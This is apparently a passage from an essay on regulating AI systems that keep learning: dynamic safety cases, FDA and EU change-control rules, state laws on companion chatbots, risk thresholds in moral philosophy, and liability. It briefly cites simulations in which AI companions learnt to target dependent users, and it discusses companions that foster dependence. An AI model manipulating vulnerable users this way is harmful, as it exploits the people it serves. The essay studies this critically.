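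AMLAS suits a model that finishes learning before people use it. A developer who retrains the model every few months can repeat the later stages each time, but nobody can do this for a controller that changes after every reading. Its maker would need evidence that covers whatever the controller learns, such as the proof about the dose limit.

### Safety cases that change with the system

A safety case can also go out of date when the system stays the same but its users or surroundings change. In 2015 Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed *dynamic* safety cases, which engineers revise as operating data arrive. Such a case links its claims to measurements, so when a measurement changes, engineers can see which parts need attention.

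The maker of the insulin controller could have software check the pumps' records against the assumption that one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 30 to 50 mg/dL. If too many readings implied a larger drop, the software would mark the assumption and every claim that depends on it as unsupported. The maker would then have to lower the dose limit, restrict the pump's use or explain the readings.

Lee and colleagues explain why AI systems need this more than conventional machines. Engineers design a conventional machine to a specification, whereas developers often discover what a large AI model can do only after training it. Testers may also have no agreed right answers, so they compare the system with a person or an older system that nobody certified. If a company builds a companion on another company's model, that model may change without notice, and the safety case would then describe a system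 the company no longer runs.

Lee and colleagues offer reusable templates and four patterns of argument to make such safety cases easier to write. One pattern is for systems that developers keep updating, and another is for showing that a system adds little risk compared with what it replaces. They also envisage software that updates the case after each test, and a registry in which regulators can trace changes between versions. Their case study shows how to apply the templates, but it concerns a government system for evaluating tenders, so it gives little evidence that the templates prevent injuries.

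Evidence from everyday use is scarce more generally. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies of ways to monitor and audit machine learning after release. Many proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic conditions. The tools often detected or recorded a problem without linking it to a person responsible for acting on it. They also note that a model's predictions can get worse while ordinary measures, such as processor and memory use, look normal.

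A dynamic safety case needs limits that the maker cannot relax alone. Otherwise, if severe lows rise from 0.8% to 1.5% of users, the maker may be tempted to bring the claim back into line with the evidence by raising the claimed limit from 1% to 2% instead of fixing the controller.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for training as well. A case written only for release comes too late if a model can already act on outside systems during training. But a training case is harder to write, because the model's capabilities will depend on the training the case is supposed to justify.

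### Confirmation bias and independent review

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She would rather have them look for ways the system could cause harm.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Its safety case, completed the year before, had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The safety case was written largely as paperwork to confirm this assumption, and it left many hazards unresolved.

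Defenders of safety cases reply that any method of approval can suffer from this bias, and that a written argument at least gives critics something to attack. Haddon-Cave himself recommended reforming safety cases into shorter "risk cases" that would keep attention on what could go wrong. Some engineers suggest recording every serious defeater in the case, along with the answer to it. If the insulin maker had asked a team to find three ways to defeat its case, someone would probably have asked about exercise.

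Independent review is the most common remedy. Lee and colleagues suggest that government bodies or accredited outside organisations should check that a safety case is complete, that its evidence is authentic and that its safeguards still work. But the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had failed to do its job properly. A reviewer who is paid by the developer and sees only the evidence the developer chooses to share may be no harder to convince than the developer. Reviewers need access to the system itself and the power to stop its release.

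The evidence on both sides comes mostly from case histories, because few researchers have compared projects that used safety cases with similar projects that did not. It still seems sensible to set the pass mark before seeing the results, because a bad result is then harder to excuse. Medical regulators have made this part of their rules for software that changes.

### Changes approved in advance

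In the United States, a manufacturer must generally apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress allowed the agency to authorise such changes in advance, as part of a *predetermined change control plan*. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts: a list of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If a change meets the criteria set in the protocol, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. If a change fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the problem, it should record the failure and not make the change.

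A plan may include changes that software makes automatically and changes that differ from one patient to the next. The FDA says it will consider the automatic ones, but recognises that they are more complicated and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for them. A plan for an insulin controller could let the controller's estimate of how much one unit of insulin lowers blood glucose vary between 30 and 50. An estimate of 60 would be outside the plan, so the maker would need a new authorisation before letting the controller use it.

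The guidance also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version. The comparison with the original can catch a gradual decline that comparisons with the latest version would miss. Suppose an alarm detects 90% of emergencies, and an update passes if its detection rate is at most two percentage points below the previous version's. After five updates that each lose two points, the alarm would detect only 80%, although every update had passed.

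Plans cover only changes that somebody has foreseen. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software warns hospital staff when a patient becomes unstable, and its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. The retrained version can also predict instability before it begins, but the manufacturer cannot advertise this ability without a new application because the plan had no method for testing it. In another example, a manufacturer makes a planned change to ventilator software but has to judge the results by a different standard from the one in its protocol, so it would also need to submit a new application.

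The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), manufacturers can still make the changes their plans cover without applying separately for each one.

Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, had one. The researchers found all four elements they looked for in 72% of the plans. They used FDA databases, so the elements missing from the other dozen or so plans may exist in confidential files. They call the low uptake a missed opportunity, but some manufacturers may not intend to change their devices.

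One such plan covered an update to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. No patient's data could appear in both training and testing, and the developers checked that the update did not make the results unacceptably worse for particular groups of patients. The procedure was careful, but it replaced one frozen system with another, so Fibresolve is not an example of a device that keeps learning with each patient.

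The FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, an app that controls insulin doses, after reviewing the company's procedures and acceptance criteria for later modifications, including connections to other devices. It also cleared the software of the iLet insulin system. The FDA says the iLet's algorithm "learns over time" how much insulin its user needs. The iLet's doses change as it learns, but its learning procedure can stay the same, as Turing said of learning machines, so a regulator can examine that procedure before anyone uses the system.

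The FDA's standard for these plans is "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. Under its regulations, this means that a device's probable benefits outweigh its probable risks. For the iLet, the agency asked whether the software was substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Both standards accept some risk. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a change made under a plan is exempt from further review only if the device remains safe and effective.

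### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems. The maker must show that the system conforms to the Act before selling it, and again after any "substantial modification". Changes that the maker determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial, even if the system makes them by learning in use. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how much detail the maker must give about these changes. "The controller may adapt to its user" is clearly too vague and "the estimate may move between 30 and 50" is probably precise enough, but many descriptions will fall in between.

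*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers to sell devices with static models. The reform would add change control plans to EU law on medical devices, but only for changes that manufacturers can foresee when they apply.

The Act also deals with systems whose outputs influence what they learn next. Suppose a hospital's triage system wrongly gives people from one district low priority. Doctors then examine fewer of them and find fewer illnesses, so the system learns to give them even lower priority. Makers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate such feedback or reduce it as far as possible. This allows some feedback to remain, and the Act's general rule for high-risk systems likewise requires only that the risk left after all protective measures be acceptable.

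These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for some systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Under the original Act, those products include medical devices.

Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort a person's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Because the ban covers effects as well as intentions, a developer whose AI companion learnt to target dependent users, as the models did in Williams and colleagues' simulations, might break the law without meaning to.

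This ban is the closest the Act comes to "never", but it forbids a kind of conduct and does not guarantee that nobody will be hurt. Its list of vulnerabilities does not include gullibility or loneliness. A lonely man of 80 might rely on his age, but a lonely man of 40 might have to show that his isolation was a specific social situation, that the companion had exploited it, and that this had caused significant harm. A separate ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques protects everyone, but being pleasant to talk to every evening may not count as manipulation.

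### Learned and learning systems in aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" systems, which finish learning before use, from "learning" systems, which continue to learn in operation. Engineers can test a learned system before it flies, much as they test other software. A learning system would also need assurance throughout its life, because it may change after testing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers only learned systems.

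The caution makes sense for airliners. If each of 1,000 aircraft learnt from its own flights, the fleet would soon have 1,000 versions of the software, and flying hours on one would be weaker evidence of the others' safety. Even for frozen software, aviation regulators accept a very low risk of catastrophe and do not promise that none will happen.

The distinction works less well for a companion. A rule based only on whether the model's parameters change would classify the companion as a learned system, although its notes keep changing its behaviour.

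### State laws on companion chatbots

An AI system that people use for company is not usually a medical device in the United States, because the legal definition depends on whether the maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. State legislatures have begun to regulate such systems. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, counts around 100 chatbot bills introduced in 2026, of which 16 had become law by the end of July.

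New York passed the first such law in 2025, requiring operators of AI companions to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. California followed the same year with SB 243, which requires operators to have a protocol to prevent their companions from producing content about suicide or self-harm. For users they know to be minors, operators must also block sexually explicit material, disclose that the chatbot is not human and remind them every three hours to take a break.

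Several other states have modelled proposals on California's. Common provisions include referrals to crisis services, annual safety reports and a ban on chatbots claiming to be licensed medical professionals. These laws mostly require specific precautions and do not set an acceptable rate of harm. A user could die by suicide even if the operator followed every procedure, and the death alone would not show that the operator had broken the law.

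JCOTS identifies several weaknesses. California exempted smart speakers and video games at the industry's request, after which many advocacy groups withdrew their support for the bill. Nobody has defined "reasonable efforts", and the states generally have no technical agency that could do so. Enforcement usually depends on attorneys general who already have too much work. None of the common provisions requires operators to get approval for updates, so an operator could retrain a companion every week.

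Federal proposals go further in some respects. The GUARD Act would ban minors from using AI companions. Another bill, which has passed the House of Representatives, would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human and to give minors crisis resources and reminders to take breaks. Congress had not passed any chatbot law by August 2026.

A Virginia Senate bill, which the legislature sent to JCOTS for study, comes closest to addressing the lonely man's problem. It would require large operators to identify users who are becoming emotionally dependent and to reduce the risk. Operators would also have to tell the attorney general within 15 days about any known death, suicide attempt or severe injury linked to the chatbot. These reports would help regulators discover harm that companies might otherwise not disclose, but they would not cover a man who gradually stops seeing his friends.

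The same bill includes a precaution that could do harm. If a user showed signs of a mental health crisis, the operator would have to try to notify the emergency services within 24 hours. With a classifier like the one described earlier, about seven in eight reports would be mistaken and could send police to people who were in no danger.

JCOTS acknowledges there is little evidence that particular design features cause harm across the population. It recommends acting anyway, because some known cases are very serious and companies hold much of the information researchers need. It also suggests that the legislature review the new data after a year, so the law can change as the evidence improves.

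One of its options is to exempt chatbots with certain built-in limits, such as being unable to resume earlier conversations from memory. This would treat the ability to adapt to a user over time as a risk in itself. A developer could qualify by deleting the companion's notes after every conversation, but then the man would have to tell it again each evening that his mother had died.

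## What standard should replace "never"

Regulators accept some risk from adaptive systems, and no assurance method removes all of it. "Never" could still be a rule about conduct. A developer might admit that accidents will happen but hold that some acts, such as sacrificing one user for the comfort of the rest, are wrong however much good they do. Philosophers call such a rule an absolute prohibition. It is clear when people know what their acts will do, but a developer usually knows only that a reply or a dose might injure someone.

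### The two skiers

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers how an absolute rule against killing innocent people could apply to an act that only might kill one. If the rule forbids any risk of death, it forbids almost everything, since even a drive to the shops could kill a pedestrian. If it forbids only acts that are certain to kill, it hardly ever applies. It seems more sensible to set a threshold, such as forbidding any act with a risk above 10% and letting people weigh smaller risks against the benefits.

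Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue that thresholds lead to a paradox. In their example, two skiers are coming down a mountain by different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. He may kill a skier who is trying to commit murder, but never one who hasn't noticed the danger.

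Suppose each skier has an 8% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. With a threshold of 10%, the marksman may shoot the first skier, whatever he does about the second, and he may shoot the second, whatever he does about the first. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

1 − 0.92² ≈ 15%,

so he may not shoot both. The rule permits each act and forbids the pair.

Suppose the developer of a companion chatbot forbids anything with more than a one-in-a-million chance of seriously injuring someone, and each reply has a 0.9-in-a-million chance of doing so. Each reply is within the limit, but any two together exceed it, with a combined risk of about 1.8 in a million.

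Huemer's example is a criminal court that must never knowingly punish the innocent. If the threshold is a 10% chance of innocence and the court convicts only when the chance is a thousandth of that, or one in 10,000, a million convictions would still include about 100 innocent people. If the threshold applies to all trials together, no large country could have criminal courts. If it applies to each juror's own record, the proof needed to convict a defendant would depend on which trials the jurors had served in before. Similarly, a companion that had to keep its total risk below a fixed threshold would become more cautious with every reply, until it could say nothing.

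### How absolutists reply

Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, argues that absolutists should assess each choice separately. They already refuse to tell one lie now to avoid telling five later, so they have no reason to add up risks across choices. On this view the marksman may shoot both skiers, because each shot is a separate, permitted choice. Tarsney says he may also kill both with one bullet, provided he could have shot either alone. But if he can only shoot both or neither, he faces a single choice with a 15% risk, and the rule forbids shooting. Tarsney admits that this difference is extremely counterintuitive.

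Releasing a companion is more like shooting both skiers with the only bullet. The developer can change how the companion treats different kinds of user, but nobody approves each reply before it goes out, so a few decisions cover millions of conversations. The total risk across those conversations would exceed any plausible threshold, even if the risk from each reply were below it.

Critics also complain that any threshold is arbitrary. Tarsney derives one from a case in which he may have promised to help a friend paint her house but would rather go to a game. For an absolutist, keeping a promise is better than any pleasure, and breaking one is worse than any boredom. If the chance that he promised is 50%, painting gives him an even chance of the best outcome, while going to the game gives him an even chance of the worst. Painting is at least as likely as the game to give him an outcome at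 least as good as any he might hope for, so he should paint. If the chance is 49%, the game is more likely to give him at least a pleasant afternoon (51% against 49%), and the argument fails.

So 50% is not arbitrary, but it is far too high for serious harm. Tarsney accepts that a judge should care about a 49% chance that the defendant is innocent, and allows that stricter principles may explain why. His argument would not help a developer decide whether one injury in 10,000 is acceptable.

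Another reply is to limit the risk to each person instead of the risk that anyone suffers. This standard would permit courts, which are almost certain to punish a few innocent people but unlikely to punish any particular one. Huemer objects with the case of a soldier who can end a war in one of two ways. He can shoot a man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or he can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy its million innocent inhabitants. If the limit is 10%, he may not shoot the man but may have a city destroyed, because each inhabitant of the ten cities has a risk of exactly 10%.

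Huemer also notes that the paradox returns when several acts endanger the same person, although he thinks such cases are less common. With a companion, such cases are normal, because a man who receives 3,000 replies bears the risk of all of them.

Some philosophers would let people ignore very small risks. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith imagines a doctor with three medicines for a fatal disease. All three cure it, but they can kill the patient, with probabilities of 20%, 1% and one in 100 million. The doctor should obviously choose the third. But if a death counts as infinitely bad, any chance of it is infinitely bad too, so all three medicines are equally bad. Smith follows Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2017) in treating a small enough risk as no risk, which makes the third medicine acceptable.

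Ignored risks add up when a companion has millions of conversations. Smith proposes defining negligible risks by how abnormal the outcome would be, not by how improbable it is. A developer could then ignore the risk of a freak accident, but probably not the risk that a depressed user takes a careless reply badly, since this may be rare without being abnormal.

Lazar and Lee-Stronach, in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, argue that absolutists can use ordinary expected utility without infinite values. Suppose each extra headache counts for less than the one before, so that no number of headaches adds up to more than 1 unit of badness, and a death counts as 1,000. Then no number of headaches outweighs a death, but enough of them can outweigh a risk of death below one in a thousand. The drawback, as Smith points out, is that the millionth person's headache matters much less than the first person's,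 though it hurts just as much.

Huemer prefers to give up absolute priority. A wrong of weight *W* then counts as *p* × *W* when its probability is *p*, and a large enough benefit can outweigh it. People who think rights should never be traded off will find this hard to accept, but it allows us to distinguish between the three medicines. The absolutists' replies also allow some risk of the forbidden act, unless they forbid nearly everything. Either way, someone has to specify how much risk is acceptable, and compared with what.

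### Four standards for a person in crisis

Suppose a woman is thinking of suicide at three in the morning. Her doctor's surgery is closed, nobody is answering the crisis line, and she has no one to ring, but she has an AI companion on her phone.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people in her position, 20 would seriously hurt themselves that night without the companion. With it, 14 would, because it would protect nine people but harm three who would otherwise have been safe. A competent crisis counsellor would have reduced the number to eight. These invented figures show how much four common standards can differ.

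| Standard | Verdict on the companion |
|---|---|
| As good as a competent human | Fails, with 14 injured against 8 |
| Better than the help the person would otherwise get | Passes, with 14 injured against 20 |
| Risk reduced as far as reasonably practicable | Depends on what else the developer could do, and at what cost |
| No deployment to people who cannot consent | Fails if the crisis has left them unable to consent |

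The human standard resembles the one courts apply to professionals, who must show the skill of a competent member of their profession. It prevents a developer from selling poor counselling as good enough. But no counsellor is available to the woman, so withholding the companion because it fails to match one would leave six more people in every 1,000 injured. The standard also doesn't specify which human to use for comparison. A developer who sells the companion as a friend could ask people to compare it with an ordinary friend, who might handle the conversation worse than a counsellor.

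Comparing the companion with the help she would otherwise get avoids this problem, but that test can be far too easy to pass. If she has nobody to ring because she has spent two years talking to the companion instead of her friends, the companion has helped to lower the standard it is judged by. An institution can also lower it, as when an American charity planned to close its eating disorders helpline while promoting a chatbot. A fairer baseline would be the help she would have had if the companion had never existed. Even with that baseline, comparing totals hides the three people the companion harmed.

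"Reasonably practicable" is a term from British safety law. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed by a collapsing roadway, the Court of Appeal explained that an employer must weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it. The employer may leave the risk in place only if the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to it. Suppose the companion's developer could reduce the injuries from 14 to 10 by paying for a night team of counsellors to take over such conversations. Under this standard, the developer must hire them unless the cost is grossly disproportionate, even though the companion is already better than no companion.

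A developer could meet this standard by taking every affordable precaution and still sell something worse than no help. Britain's Health and Safety Executive therefore treats some risks as normally intolerable whatever the benefits, including a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 for members of the public. A similar limit on serious injury would ban the companion, which injures three in 1,000 people who would have been safe without it. But the limit is meant for risks that an industry imposes on its neighbours. The companion's risks fall on the same people who stand to gain from it, and nobody can tell beforehand which of them will be among the nine and which among the three.

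The consent standard is the strictest. Someone in an acute crisis may be unable to weigh the risks of relying on a chatbot, so her agreement may not count for much. But keeping the companion from everyone in such a crisis protects three people and leaves nine worse off. No classifier reliably detects who is in crisis, so the developer would also cut off many people who are not. The rule makes more sense where a safer alternative exists, or where the product offers the excluded group little benefit.

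The woman could also consent in advance, by deciding while she is well whether the companion should keep talking to her in a crisis, contact her sister or connect her to a stranger. Some psychiatric patients already make advance statements of this kind about their treatment. Advance consent would not help someone who first opens the app during a crisis. It also requires the developer to be honest about the risk, because a user who has read that the companion will never harm her has not agreed to a three-in-1,000 chance that it will.

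For the woman with no other help, the best of these tests is whether the companion leaves people like her better off than they would have been without it, measured from a baseline it did not create. Reasonable practicability should also apply, because being better than nothing does not justify omitting an easy precaution. Both tests are easier to apply to the insulin controller, since a user's own injections give a measurable baseline.

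### One standard or a stricter one for machines

Turing's plea for fair play suggests judging people and machines by the same standard. If a human counsellor and a machine companion injure the same number of people, their victims are equally badly hurt, and a stricter standard for the companion may deprive someone of the only help available. But a count of injuries can miss differences between the two.

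A machine's error repeats across the people it serves. Suppose 10,000 counsellors see 100 clients each, and every counsellor has an independent 1% chance of a dangerous blind spot, such as missing a certain sign of psychosis. About 100 counsellors will have it, and they will see about 10,000 clients. If one companion talks to the same million people and has a 1% chance of the same blind spot, it also exposes 10,000 people on average, but the actual number is either zero or a million. A regulator could reasonably require a much smaller chance of an error on that scale, because it might overwhelm every service that could repair the damage. But a developer can correct the companion for everyone in a day, whereas somebody would have to find and retrain each of the 100 counsellors.

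It also matters whom a machine acts for. Thoma's *Risk imposition by artificial agents* calls this the moral proxy problem. If an insulin controller acts for its user, it could take the risks he would take for himself. He might accept a slightly higher chance of low blood sugar in return for better glucose control. If it acts for the manufacturer, the same setting is a policy for a million people, and the manufacturer can predict roughly how many of them will have seizures.

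Manufacturers can also decide in advance who bears the risk. Kauppinen makes this point about cars in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* Their designers can build in principles for distributing risk, whereas a human driver would have to react in the moment. A higher glucose target for every insulin user would protect the few who sleep through alarms, but everyone else would have high glucose more often. Setting the target for each user would be fairer, provided the controller has a record of who lives alone. The distribution is harder to justify when the people at risk get none of the benefit, as with a companion that entertains most users but reinforces the delusions of a few. A user also can't consent on behalf of his relatives, who may also be in danger if he becomes violent.

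Another common reason for a stricter standard is weak accountability. The fear of losing her licence presumably makes a counsellor careful, and a software companion has no licence. But the company behind it has money and a reputation to lose, so weak accountability is mainly a reason to hold the company responsible, not to demand fewer errors from the software than from a person.

Dependence is a better reason. A counsellor's sessions end after an hour, and her profession expects her to work towards a time when the client no longer needs her. A companion is available all night, and its developer may earn more the longer people use it, so a harm that grows with use can become much worse than it would with a counsellor. The user may also find it hard to leave, which weakens the argument that people can stop using a bad product.

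These differences justify asking for stronger evidence before a single system reaches millions of users, and setting tighter limits on errors that all copies share and on harm that grows with use. They are not a reason to tolerate more injuries from people than from machines in general. Estrada remarks that driverless cars might reasonably face stricter rules than human drivers, which is consistent with this view as long as the rules do not keep a safer car off the road.

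### Whether people forgive machines less

Turing expected people to show a machine "no mercy" when it made a mistake. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues tested something close to this in experiments published in 2015, in which people made forecasts for money and could rely on either an algorithm or a human forecaster. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* describes the main result, that people who had seen the algorithm make errors became less likely to choose it, even over a less accurate human. The researchers called this "algorithm aversion". In one type of task, the humans' errors were nearly twice as large as the algorithm's.

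Later studies support part of this result. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites a 2017 experiment by Andrew Prahl and Lyn Van Swol in which people also relied less on an algorithm's advice after seeing it err. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reports a 2021 finding that people lose trust in algorithms faster after errors, regardless of the error's severity or context.

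In 2019, however, Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that people often followed the same advice more readily when they thought it came from an algorithm, which they called "algorithm appreciation". Experts were less inclined to do so. This finding can be compatible with algorithm aversion, because people may trust an algorithm until they see it fail. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* notes that some researchers use the term "aversion" only when people reject an algorithm that is recognisably the best option, while others include any basic disapproval of algorithms.

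High expectations may explain much of the pattern. According to *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, people often expect algorithms to be perfect, so they take a single error as proof that the whole system is bad, but they tend to blame a person's error on the circumstances. If so, promising that an insulin controller will never cause harm could be harmful, because a user who believed the promise might respond to one bad night by going back to injections that give him more bad nights.

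People may also doubt that an algorithm can learn from its mistakes. An adaptive system might therefore keep their trust more easily than a frozen one, whether or not it deserves that trust. Control has a similar effect. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) explains that users who can adjust an algorithm's predictions feel able to correct its errors. An insulin user who could change every dose might feel safer even if his changes made the doses worse.

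Most of these experiments measured whether people would rely on an algorithm, not whether they forgave it. Someone can stop using a bad forecaster without blaming anyone. The tasks were also very different from talking to a companion every evening. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that earlier studies presented advice in fixed forms, such as simple cues or written explanations. In conversation, people might notice that an adviser is incompetent, or the adviser might win them over with rhetoric and emotional language. For a lonely user, forgiving too much may be more dangerous than forgiving too little.

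The experiments cannot show which standard is right. If people abandon a good controller too quickly, that is a reason to tell them its real error rate, not to make the standard stricter or looser.

### Liability for the harm that remains

Even a system that meets a sensible standard will injure some people, and somebody has to bear the cost. Under a negligence rule, the victim must show that the maker failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the maker pays for harm caused by a defect, even if the maker took reasonable care. A no-fault fund pays victims without requiring anyone to prove a defect. The United States has compensated people injured by vaccines in this way since the late 1980s, using a tax on each dose that spreads the cost among those who benefit from vaccination. A small charge on each insulin controller could fund similar compensation for the patients these devices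 injure.

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products sold from December 2026, treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. A maker therefore cannot escape liability just by showing that the controller was safe when it left the factory.

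General warnings may not protect a company. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) reports that a German court held Google liable that year for false answers in its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defence that users knew not to trust AI blindly, because nothing in the answers indicated that they were unreliable. The case did not concern a companion, but the same reasoning would also be a problem for a developer whose terms of service say the companion may be wrong while the companion itself sounds certain.

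Liability can prevent harm as well as pay for it, but only if victims can prove their cases. Suppose a precaution costs a developer £2 million a year and would prevent five injuries, each worth £1 million in compensation. If every victim can prove the claim, the precaution avoids £5 million in compensation. If only one in ten can, it avoids £500,000, and the developer has no financial reason to act. Few of a companion's victims are likely to be able to prove their claims, because they would have to show how their lives would have gone without it. The developer also holds the conversation records and knows which version of the model was running. The directive addresses some of this by allowing courts to order disclosure of evidence, and to presume a defect or its effect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

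Compensation does little for someone who has died. A small developer may also be unable to pay it, which is a reason to require insurance. An insurer would want to know about updates before they were released, and might charge more for an AI companion that changed every week. It would have no reason to charge more for one that slowly replaced its users' friends, unless a court would count the lost friendships as an injury.
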